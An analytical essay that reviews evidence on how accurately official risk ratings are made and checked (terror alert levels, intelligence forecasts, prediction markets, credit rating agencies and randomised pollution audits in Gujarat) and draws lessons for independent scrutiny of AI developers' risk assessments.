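GAO's auditors were able to examine the procedure, and in June 2004 they reported that the department had not yet officially documented how it would tell federal agencies and states about a change in threat level. Those agencies and states had complained about the threat information they received and the cost of heightened alerts.

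Five years later, a task force reviewed the system for the department. Its members agreed that the public was at best indifferent and that at worst there was "a disturbing lack of public confidence in the system", the Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reported. They split over whether to scrap the colours, but agreed that blue should replace yellow as the normal level and that the department should lower a raised level within 15 days unless credible intelligence supported keeping it. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) adds that they saw "enduring merit" in an alert system but wanted three levels instead of five.

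The task force also asked the department to set criteria for issuing an alert and a protocol for applying them to new information. According to passages quoted by Security Debrief, the task force found that no staff were dedicated to managing the system in a crisis. So after seven years, the system still had no adequate written rule linking the evidence to the colour. AI developers have done better here, since their policies at least describe the thresholds they apply.

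In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Each alert describes a particular threat and expires on a stated date unless the department renews it. The threshold for an alert was so high that the department issued none in the first four and a half years, which included the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. In December 2015 it added bulletins, which describe general trends in the threat and also expire. Officials must make the case again if they want a warning to continue past its expiry date. The date also gives a forecast question a natural deadline, which the old "elevated" level did not provide.

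### Pressure to raise the level

Critics of the colour code suspected that the government raised the level for political gain. The best-known evidence comes from the 2009 memoir of Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. *The Test of Our Times* describes a discussion on the weekend before the presidential election of November 2004, just after Osama bin Laden had released a video. Attorney General John Ashcroft and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued for raising the level, but Ridge saw no intelligence to justify it, and it stayed at yellow. Ridge wrote that he wondered whether the argument was about security or politics.

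Others involved rejected the suggestion. Frances Townsend, then the president's homeland security adviser, denied that politics had played any part in the discussion, and spokesmen for Ashcroft and Rumsfeld dismissed the story. When the book came out, Ridge told interviewers that he hadn't meant to accuse his colleagues of pressing him for political reasons. The review was not handled entirely by outsiders, because by then Townsend sat on the Homeland Security Advisory Council, which received the task force's report that September, according to the council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009).

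If Ridge's first account is right, the alert level stayed the same despite the pressure on that occasion because one official with the authority to object saw the same intelligence as everyone else in the discussion. An outside forecaster would have seen only the video and an unchanged level.

The sociologist Robb Willer's 2004 study, *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings*, tested whether warnings raised a president's approval. It compared 131 Gallup polls, taken between February 2001 and May 2004, with 26 occasions when the press reported a government warning. Approval of President Bush rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, which is hard to explain as a judgement of his record on terrorism.

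This is evidence of a motive but little evidence that anyone acted on it, since a warning can be both popular and justified. There were only 26 warnings, and many came in the months after September 2001 or around the invasion of Iraq, when other events were also moving the polls. Willer counted warnings of many kinds, and most were not changes in the colour-coded alert level.

### The London bombings

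The British case appears to show the opposite error. On 26 May 2005, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which brings together staff from several British agencies, lowered the national threat level from "severe general" to "substantial". It judged that no group then had both the intent and the ability to attack the country. On 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which can see secret material, examined the decision and reported in May 2006. It concluded that lowering the level had not been unreasonable given the intelligence available, and that the change was unlikely to have made the emergency services less alert. "Substantial" still meant a serious threat. MI5 had come across two of the bombers on the edge of another investigation but had not treated them as a priority. The Centre had based its assessment on the plots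 it knew about, which did not include this one. An AI developer runs a similar risk when it bases a rating on the absence of alarming test results.

The committee also asked for more openness about the levels, which the government had kept secret. In August 2006 the government began publishing them, using a simpler five-level scale.

One attack can't establish that the May 2005 rating was wrong. Suppose "substantial" had meant a 10% chance of an attack in the next three months and "severe general" a 20% chance. Even if the Centre was perfectly calibrated, one in ten of the quarters it rated "substantial" would contain an attack, and the quarter that included July 2005 could have been one of them. An attack is twice as likely at 20% as at 10%, so the July attack should shift opinion modestly towards the view that the Centre was too relaxed.

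Distinguishing a true chance of 10% per quarter from one of 20% would take many more quarters at the same threat level. Over ten years, or 40 quarters, attacks would occur in an average of four quarters if the chance were 10% and eight if it were 20%. Luck alone would often move either number by two or more, so even a decade of data might not be enough. Warnings would also look less accurate if they helped the police foil plots.

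These percentages are invented, because the British government never said what probability "substantial" stood for, or over what period. The definitions published later don't give numbers either. "Severe", for example, means an attack is "highly likely". Britain stayed at "severe" or above from August 2014 to November 2019. That rating was wrong nearly all the time if "highly likely" meant within a week, but clearly right if it meant within five years. Nobody can calculate a Brier score without a probability, a deadline and a definition of an attack.

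A US intelligence directive reduces the vagueness of agencies' reports by giving each of seven approved probability phrases a numerical range. "Likely", for example, means 55% to 80%. A critic can then score the middle of the range against what happened. AI developers could publish a similar table, but it would need finer divisions at the bottom, because the directive's lowest range is 1% to 5% and a catastrophe with a 1% chance is far more worrying than one with a 0.01% chance.

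### Scoring the analysts

Some intelligence forecasts include numerical probabilities. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 such forecasts from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The unit's analysts might, for example, judge it very unlikely (1 in 10) that two countries would start a war within six months. Subject experts then judged whether each event had happened.

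The average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better and saying 50% every time would score 0.25. In 94% of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes also split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration
0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first part, 0.240, is what someone would score by always stating the overall frequency of the events. Discrimination is how much the analysts improved on that score by giving higher probabilities to the events that happened. Miscalibration is the penalty for probabilities that didn't match how often the events happened. The analysts did very well on discrimination. Their miscalibration was small and came mostly from caution, as events they gave a 75% chance happened closer to 90% of the time.

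Because the error ran in one direction, Mandel and Barnes could correct it with a formula. It replaces a forecast f by

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ),

which pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 when a is greater than 1. With a = 2.2, the value that worked best, a forecast of 75% becomes 92%. The correction cut the typical gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose a using the same forecasts that they then corrected, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller.

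The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, which fits the idea that they grew cautious when a mistake would have serious consequences. If AI developers' experts behave the same way, their declarations may overstate the chance of some dangers for reasons unrelated to publicity. But unlike those experts, the analysts weren't assessing their employer's product.

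Mandel and Barnes left about a fifth of the numerical forecasts out of the main result because their outcomes were too ambiguous to settle. Including them with rough outcome values, such as 0.5 for unknown, raised the average to 0.090. Another 16% or so of forecasts used words like "could" or "might" instead of a number. Treating those as 50% gave an average of 0.097, which is still good.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a larger follow-up, examined 3,622 predictions and converted verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers where possible. The 2,013 converted forecasts were again well calibrated and somewhat underconfident, so verbal forecasts can be scored when there is an agreed translation. The remaining 44% could not be converted into numbers.

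These results are the best evidence that official experts with secret information can judge risk well, but they are hard to apply to catastrophes. An uncertainty of 0.240 means that the events happened about 40% or about 60% of the time, whereas catastrophes are rare. The unit's scale also had no step between zero and 10%, so an analyst couldn't have recorded a 2% chance of disaster.

### Reports against a prediction market

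In 2010, the US intelligence agencies set up a prediction market on their classified network, where analysts traded points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used it to test the agencies' written reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, and turned each forecast into a question on the market.

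The reports contained phrases such as "we cannot rule out", so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to read them and estimate the probability that each one implied. On average, the analysts' estimates were 0.416 away from the outcome (0 or 1), and the market's were 0.302 away. The market had newer information because its questions were posted weeks or months after the reports came out. But the market's lead was smallest where the delay was longest, which suggests that newer information was not the main reason for its lead.

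Two or more readers answered 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those questions their figures differed by 50 percentage points or more. These readers were professionals reading reports from their own community, so outsiders are unlikely to agree more closely on what an AI developer means by "low but not negligible".

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the study had mostly measured the five readers. Each had given a personal forecast before reading the report, and the two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.52. The readers' average accuracy in interpreting reports also tracked their own accuracy as forecasters almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, though across only five people. Their personal forecasts were about as good as the market's:

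| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the reports | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

Mandel argued that if lone analysts could match the market, there was little evidence that the crowd had added anything. He wanted a cleaner trial in which two groups of analysts answered the same questions, one using traditional methods and the other using the market.

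In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that two forecasts of the same event will be correlated even if neither influences the other. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies out a website's forecast will produce two similar lists, because summer is warmer in both. A better test compares one reader's interpretation with another reader's personal view. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 when both figures came from the same person. The squares of these correlations differ by about 0.12, so Lehner and Stastny estimated that readers' own opinions accounted for roughly 12% of the variation in their interpretations.

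They also said that they had scored the reports as readers understood them, and had never tried to recover what the writers privately believed. This seems a fair way to treat a public risk rating too, since the public can act only on what it understands. But a poor score may then reflect bad writing instead of bad judgement, and Mandel is right that we can't tell which from the study.

Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, and both the market and the reports overestimated the chances. Of the 15 events that the market put at around 70%, four happened. A forecaster who had known the overall rate in advance and said 18% every time would have scored about 0.15, which compares well with every score in the table. The comparison is rough, because Mandel counted each reader's answer to a question separately. The reports dealt with alarming possibilities, and people asked about a list of them may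 easily forget that most don't happen. A panel asked about an AI developer's list of dangers could make the same mistake.

The reports had some value beyond their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from the one implied by the report they had just read, and in 32 of those cases the change improved the forecast. The readers had apparently used the report's evidence to reject its conclusion.

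### Outsiders against insiders

Forecasting enthusiasts often claim that talented amateurs beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. If that were true, it would be a strong argument for letting outsiders check AI developers. The claim goes back to a November 2013 newspaper column by David Ignatius, and its proponents usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues at IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

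Goldstein compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteer forecasters that won an IARPA tournament. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that its best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market over 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The Brier-type scores, where lower is better, were 0.15 for the project and 0.23 for the market.

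The two men also correct the popular version of the story. The project's figure came from a mixed pool of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, so the study did not compare superforecasters alone with the analysts. And fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he must have relied at least partly on something else.

More serious doubts concern the way the project combined its forecasts. Its winning formula gave more weight to people with good track records and suitable test results, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The intelligence market's forecasts were not adjusted in these ways. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by technicalities and Misha_Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb, points out that Goldstein's team picked the winning formula after seeing the results. Goldstein's team answered that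 several other formulas were within 2% of it. But a plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the intelligence market, and a market made up of the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts' market. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an IFP article by the same two researchers, puts the amateurs' like-for-like advantage at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

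The project scored its volunteers under a rule that was not quite proper, because it rewarded them for overstating the probability of an event on questions that closed early if the event happened. This may have hurt their accuracy. We also don't know whether the analysts were forecasting within their specialities, since anyone on the classified market could trade on any question.

The remaining findings are still of some use to an audit. Outsiders without secret information did about as well as insiders who had it, and good methods of combining forecasts could put the outsiders ahead. But most of the questions were about world politics, where much of the evidence is in newspapers and public records, and there is no similar daily account of what an unreleased AI model can do.

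Public forecasts can lag behind official warnings when the secret evidence is good, as they did before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. US intelligence called the risk of an invasion "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". According to IFP, Metaculus users didn't put it above 50% until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. Anyone who had used the platform to audit the official warning that winter would have concluded that Washington was exaggerating. This is only one case, chosen because the insiders were right, and the agencies' verbal warnings can't be compared directly with the platform's probabilities. Still, a gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates is a reason to ask what the insiders know, and doesn't by itself show who is mistaken.

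### Public objection and official indifference

A forecasting scheme can be cancelled before anyone learns whether it is accurate. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was planning the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded contracts on political and economic developments in the Middle East. Sample images on its website included an assassination and the overthrow of a king. Two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it on 28 July as a betting parlour for terrorism and atrocities, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

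The senators objected on moral grounds that traders would profit from deaths and that a terrorist might bet on his own attack. Both problems would remain even if the market's prices were accurate. A public market on whether an AI model will help to kill thousands of people would draw the same objection. Scored polls, in which forecasters state probabilities and win no money from the event, avoid most of it.

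The later classified market caused no scandal and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but hardly anyone used the forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one participant's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market in its ten years. No agency would take responsibility for it, and its funding ended in 2020. According to Ingber, the British government's similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, has also closed.

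Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the market was not used more. Of these, 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of any career reward for using the market, 56% to decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or the opacity of the method. Most of those interviewed already had some connection with forecasting projects, so they may have been too ready to blame others. Many favoured requiring analysts to consult the forecasts, or at least making the forecasts an officially recognised way of challenging a report's conclusions.

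## Credit ratings, rival raters and the effect of who pays

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. They have rated many borrowers, and enough have since defaulted that researchers can check which raters did well. Borrowers usually pay the agencies that rate them, which creates a conflict of interest like that of AI developers who rate their own risk, although the agencies are at least separate companies from the borrowers. Investor-paid agencies, and traders who insure against default, produce rival estimates of the same risk, so there is evidence on whether outsiders catch bad ratings and whether their presence improves later ones.

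### How an agency makes a rating

Grades run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a borrower that has already defaulted. Grades of BBB− and above are called "investment grade", and lower ones "junk". Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt, so a borrower that slips one step, from BBB− to BB+, can lose many of its lenders at once.

Analysts study the borrower's accounts, meet its managers and recommend a grade to a committee, which votes on it. The agency then publishes the grade free of charge, and the borrower pays for the rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011) report in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that in 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500. At 0.0425%, rating a $500 million bond would cost $212,500.

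The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. According to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, they switched in 1970 to the present issuer-pays arrangement, in which the rated party pays the rater. Becker and Milbourn mention one likely reason, the spread of cheap photocopying, which let subscribers pass ratings on to people who hadn't paid. Issuer-pays also gives the agencies more information to use, since they use a company's confidential information only if the company pays them.

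The agencies' standard defence is that an inflated rating would cost them more in reputation than it earned in fees. Suppose an agency can make an extra profit G by inflating a rating, investors have a probability q of finding out, and the agency would then lose future profits worth V. Honesty pays if

G < q × V.

With G at $1 million, q at 10% and V at $20 million, the expected loss is $2 million and the agency should stay honest. If a new competitor cuts the agency's future profits to $8 million, the expected loss falls to $0.8 million and inflating the rating becomes profitable. The defence also weakens when q is small, as it is when defaults are rare or come many years after the rating.

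### Enron and the mortgage securities

Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies, rated the energy company Enron investment grade until 28 November 2001. Enron filed for bankruptcy four days later. Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, had cut Enron to junk weeks earlier. The large agencies had a reason to hesitate that was unrelated to fees. A downgrade to junk would have let lenders demand billions of dollars immediately and would probably have ended a rescue by a rival company, so the downgrade itself might have caused the bankruptcy. The agencies also complained that Enron had lied to them, which their access to confidential information had not prevented.

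The mortgage crisis did more damage to the rating agencies' reputation because they made so many errors. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and divided each bundle into slices called tranches. The top tranche lost money only after losses had wiped out all the tranches below it. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) repeated the process with tranches of other securities. Agencies could rate most of the resulting debt AAA even if the underlying loans were poor, provided the loans were unlikely to default together.

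A simplified example shows how much depends on that condition. Take 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a top tranche that loses money if more than 20 default. If the loans default independently, the chance of a loss is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a housing crash, and that each loan has a 32% chance of default in a crash and a 2% chance otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the top tranche now has about a 10% chance of losing money. An AI developer that relies on several safeguards makes a similar assumption about whether they would fail together.

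The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz's *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) found that 64% of all downgrades of structured products in 2007 and 2008 were of securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans. Collateralized debt obligations built from asset-backed securities accounted for 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide. By October 2008, Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch had together lost $93 billion on them.

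The agencies had at least stated what their letter grades meant. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* includes Moody's table of the expected loss rate for each grade. Investors could therefore calculate how wrong the ratings had been, which nobody could do with Anthropic's risk level of "low".

Bad models don't explain all of the error. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA tranches that one leading agency approved for 916 CDOs with those its own model supported. In the working paper, they found that the approved tranches were 12.1% larger on average and that the model's direct output was more accurate than the agency's ratings. CDOs that did badly in the model got the largest upward adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. None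 of the likely good reasons for overruling a model easily explained these adjustments.

A separate study by the same researchers compared two teams within one agency. The ratings team dealt with issuers and set the initial rating, and the surveillance team reviewed it afterwards. The surveillance team was more accurate, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. If the ratings team had followed the surveillance team's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's main tests.

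This suggests that outsiders could ask AI developers to publish the rating their formal risk argument supports alongside the one they finally chose. Anthropic's August 2026 report allows that comparison, and in that case the company adjusted its rating towards more risk. A record of many such adjustments would show whether they usually favoured the developer.

### What traders knew before the agencies

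A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. If p is the yearly probability of default and creditors can expect to recover a share R of their money, a fair spread is roughly

s = p × (1 − R).

With a recovery rate of 40%, a spread of 3% implies a default probability of about 5% a year. The true probability is usually lower, because sellers also want payment for bearing the risk.

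Hull, Predescu and White (2004), in *The relationship between credit default swap spreads, bond yields, and credit rating announcements*, tested whether credit default swap spreads moved before Moody's acted. They used more than 200,000 quotes from a broker, covering January 1998 to May 2002. Spreads tended to rise before Moody's downgraded a company, announced that it was reviewing the company for a downgrade, or changed the company's outlook to negative. Only the review announcements contained much information that traders hadn't already priced in.

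The quarter of cases with the largest rises in spread contained 42.6% of the downgrades, 39.8% of the reviews and 50.9% of the negative outlooks, compared with the 25% of each expected by chance. Rises in spread therefore had some predictive value, but they would have been a poor basis for challenging individual ratings. Suppose Moody's downgrades 200 companies out of 10,000 in some period. The 2,500 companies with the largest rises would include about 85 of those 200. An auditor who challenged all 2,500 ratings would be right in about 3.4% of cases and would miss the other 115 downgrades.

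*The impact of credit rating announcements on credit default swap spreads*, by Finnerty, Miller and Chen, used larger samples than earlier studies and found, contrary to them, that upgrades did affect spreads. It also found that traders anticipated upgrades less well than downgrades.

Traders in credit default swaps can read a company's accounts, watch its share price and talk to its suppliers, and they make money by acting on what they learn before others do. Their record, like that of the geopolitical forecasters, therefore supports relying on outside forecasts of AI risk mainly where the relevant facts are public.

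### Raters that investors pay

A rater that sells to investors has less reason to please the borrower. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's, which borrowers pay, with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's changed its ratings less but was slower to identify companies at risk of default. Some of that delay is deliberate. Moody's prefers to wait until it is confident that a change will last, because funds that must sell junk bonds don't want a bond to be downgraded to junk and upgraded again a month later. But Moody's was still slower after Cornaggia and Cornaggia allowed for this preference.

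Rapid Ratings also did better at ranking companies by risk. The accuracy ratio measures this by pairing each company that defaulted with each one that didn't. It is the share of pairs in which the rater gave the defaulter the worse grade, minus the share in which it gave the defaulter the better one. A rater that gets 80% of pairs right and 20% wrong scores 0.6, and one that guesses scores zero. The calculation requires some companies to have defaulted, but it doesn't require probabilities, so it could be applied even to a scale such as "very low", "low" and "moderate", for which a Brier score can't be calculated.

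Rapid Ratings uses a computer model of company accounts, while Moody's relies on analysts and committees, so this difference in method, and not only who pays, may explain some of Rapid Ratings' advantage. In a wider comparison, *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that neither way of paying consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than investor-paid Egan-Jones. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often but cut them by several steps at once less often.

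The investor-paid agencies' lead may also have shrunk. The United States reformed its regulation of rating agencies between 2002 and 2006. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness …* (2019) found that after 2002, rating changes by each kind of agency helped predict changes by the other, while before then the investor-paid agencies had more clearly led.

An outside rater could still be useful if it made the main one more careful. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality …*, found that S&P's ratings of a company responded more to changes in its credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Markets also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes once Egan-Jones was covering the company, according to the CFA Institute's summary of the study (2014). The natural explanation is that a rival rating makes a careless or generous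 one easier to spot.

Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random, though. It had reason to start covering a company when its clients were becoming worried about it, and S&P might have paid closer attention then anyway. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially where they had stronger reasons to hide it, so S&P may have become more accurate partly because it had more information. That would be an even better result for someone who wants outside forecasts to improve AI developers' reports, since it would mean that an independent estimate brings out facts as well as opinions.

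### Another rater with the same customers

Adding a competitor that issuers also pay seems to have a different effect. Fitch was a minor agency in the mid-1990s, then grew through mergers. In the median industry, it issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare what S&P and Moody's did in industries where Fitch had become a serious rival and in those where it hadn't.

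The incumbents' ratings were 0.19 steps higher on average when Fitch's share rose by about 14 percentage points, equivalent to one company in five moving up a step. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the estimate fell to about one company in nine and was less certain. The ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

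The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting, as in the example above where V fell from $20 million to $8 million.

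They considered whether Fitch had grown most in industries where defaults were harder to predict. But company accounts predicted default just as well in those industries, so the problem seemed to be the ratings. They also doubted that companies were shopping for the most lenient agency, since Moody's and S&P rate essentially all public US corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays. Issuers of mortgage products had more power over the agencies, which could not rate those products without information that only the issuer held. AI developers are in a similar position to the mortgage issuers, because they hold information that outside forecasters need.

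Bae, Kang and Wang (2016), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute that competition from Fitch inflated ratings. After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. I would therefore put little weight on the 0.19-step increase, though the finding that ratings became worse at predicting default is a separate result. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies in which S&P's arrival as a second rater made ratings more informative.

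The evidence that agencies copied each other's leniency is more direct for CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that Moody's and S&P adjusted ratings upwards from their own models when the competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Investors paid extra for tranches with AAA grades from both agencies, yet those tranches defaulted more often than tranches with a grade from only one. Agreement between the two agencies was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because each was responding to the other and both wanted the issuer's business.

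### Three disputes over ratings

On 5 August 2011, S&P lowered its rating of the United States from AAA to AA+. The Treasury had seen a draft that afternoon and found that S&P had overstated future deficits by $2 trillion over ten years, because it had applied a new budget law's savings to the wrong baseline. S&P accepted the correction but announced the downgrade anyway. It said the correction made little difference over the next few years, lowering projected net government debt in 2015 from 81% to 79% of national income, and that its main concern was the political fight over the debt ceiling.

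The Treasury could use public budget projections to show that the figure was wrong, but no calculation could settle whether American politics justified a rating of AA+. Investors bought more Treasury bonds in the days after the downgrade, which pushed down the government's borrowing costs. Fitch made the same downgrade in 2023 and Moody's in 2025. The government has kept paying its debts, but that doesn't show the downgrades were wrong, because a borrower rated AA+ would also be expected to pay.

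The Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013, alleging that it had inflated its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs to win business while telling investors that it was objective. S&P's lawyers argued that its statements about its independence were "puffery", advertising that no reasonable investor relies on, but the judge rejected this argument. S&P also claimed that the government was punishing it for downgrading US government debt in 2011.

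S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, divided between the Justice Department and a group of states. It did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that concern about its relationships with issuers had influenced when it updated its CDO model. It also withdrew its claim that the lawsuit was retaliation. Moody's later reached its own settlement, and *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) treats the two cases as consistent with the view that having issuers pay for ratings distorts agencies' incentives. The downgrades had already shown that the ratings were bad, but finding out why required a government's power to demand internal documents.

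Egan-Jones had been right about Enron, and it cut the US government's rating before S&P did. In January 2013, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates rating agencies, penalised Egan-Jones for misstatements in a 2008 application for official recognition. The firm had claimed to have outstanding ratings on 150 issuers of asset-backed securities and 50 governments, but the SEC found that it had published no ratings of either kind. The SEC also found that the firm had let analysts rate companies whose securities they owned. Egan-Jones and its founder, Sean Egan, settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the firm lost official recognition for its ratings of asset-backed securities and governments for at least 18 months.

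Being paid by investors also created a conflict of interest, because an investor who owns a bond wants a high rating and one who has bet against it wants a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes at least three instances in which Egan, who was also the main analyst, learned which way a client had bet. The settlement established that outsiders had relied on a small firm whose internal rules nobody had been checking, but not that Egan-Jones's ratings were inaccurate. A forecasting panel would also need rules on conflicts of interest, particularly if its members owned shares in AI companies or campaigned against them.

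### Private ratings

Much lending has since moved to investment funds that lend directly to companies. Insurers buy many of these loans, and an agency often gives its rating only to the borrower and the investors. A high grade reduces the interest the borrower pays and the capital the insurer has to hold against losses. Both therefore want a generous rating, so changing who pays for it would not help much.

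In October 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that life insurers' reliance on smaller agencies could inflate assessments of these loans. Staff at the association of US state insurance regulators had earlier assessed about a hundred privately rated investments, and their grades averaged almost three steps lower than the agencies' grades. The staff may have been too strict, but this is hard to check because the loans have no public market price and most have years to run.

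The issuer-pays model has survived all of this, which *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026) takes as a sign that it has economic benefits. The paper also notes that investors still pay for other kinds of assessment, such as independent research on shares. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new structured product, so that issuers could no longer choose their rater. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never created the board, so nobody knows how assignment would have affected credit ratings.

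### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Researchers did get to test the idea on factories. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They chose about half the plants at random for a new system:

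- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying around 24,000.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the second measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

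An honest audit of a typical plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so the old price could not have paid for one. Many auditors evidently made up at least some of their readings, and they favored values just within the legal limit. The table shows the share of airborne-particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of that limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Second measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
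| Assigned auditor, central fund | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants above the particle limit, while the second measurements showed 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the plant was not their customer, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

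The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The proportion of readings within the limits hardly changed. Capping the very high readings from a few plants reduces the average effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

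The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though two results offer clues. When auditors in the new system began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution at their plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with plants in the old system. Auditors who had recently had their work checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system. But plants could still have looked for a friendly auditor under a flat fee without random assignment, and if auditors had been randomly assigned at the old price, they couldn't have afforded to take the measurements.

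The researchers went on to promote their findings within Indian agencies and to the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, and Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the comparisons of rating agencies, because it assigned plants to the new system at random. But it concerns auditors who knew how to find the right answer and had been paid not to. An outside assessor of an AI model may be honest and still not know how to measure what matters, and better incentives would help less with that.

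### Enough defaults to keep score

Becker and Milbourn tested how well ratings predicted default, using 18,651 yearly records of companies. About 1% of the records, or roughly 190, were followed by a default within three years, which was enough to show that ratings predicted default better in some industries than in others. Feedback on the ratings was still slow, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before maturity, and it was weakest for the safest grades, where the mortgage ratings went wrong.

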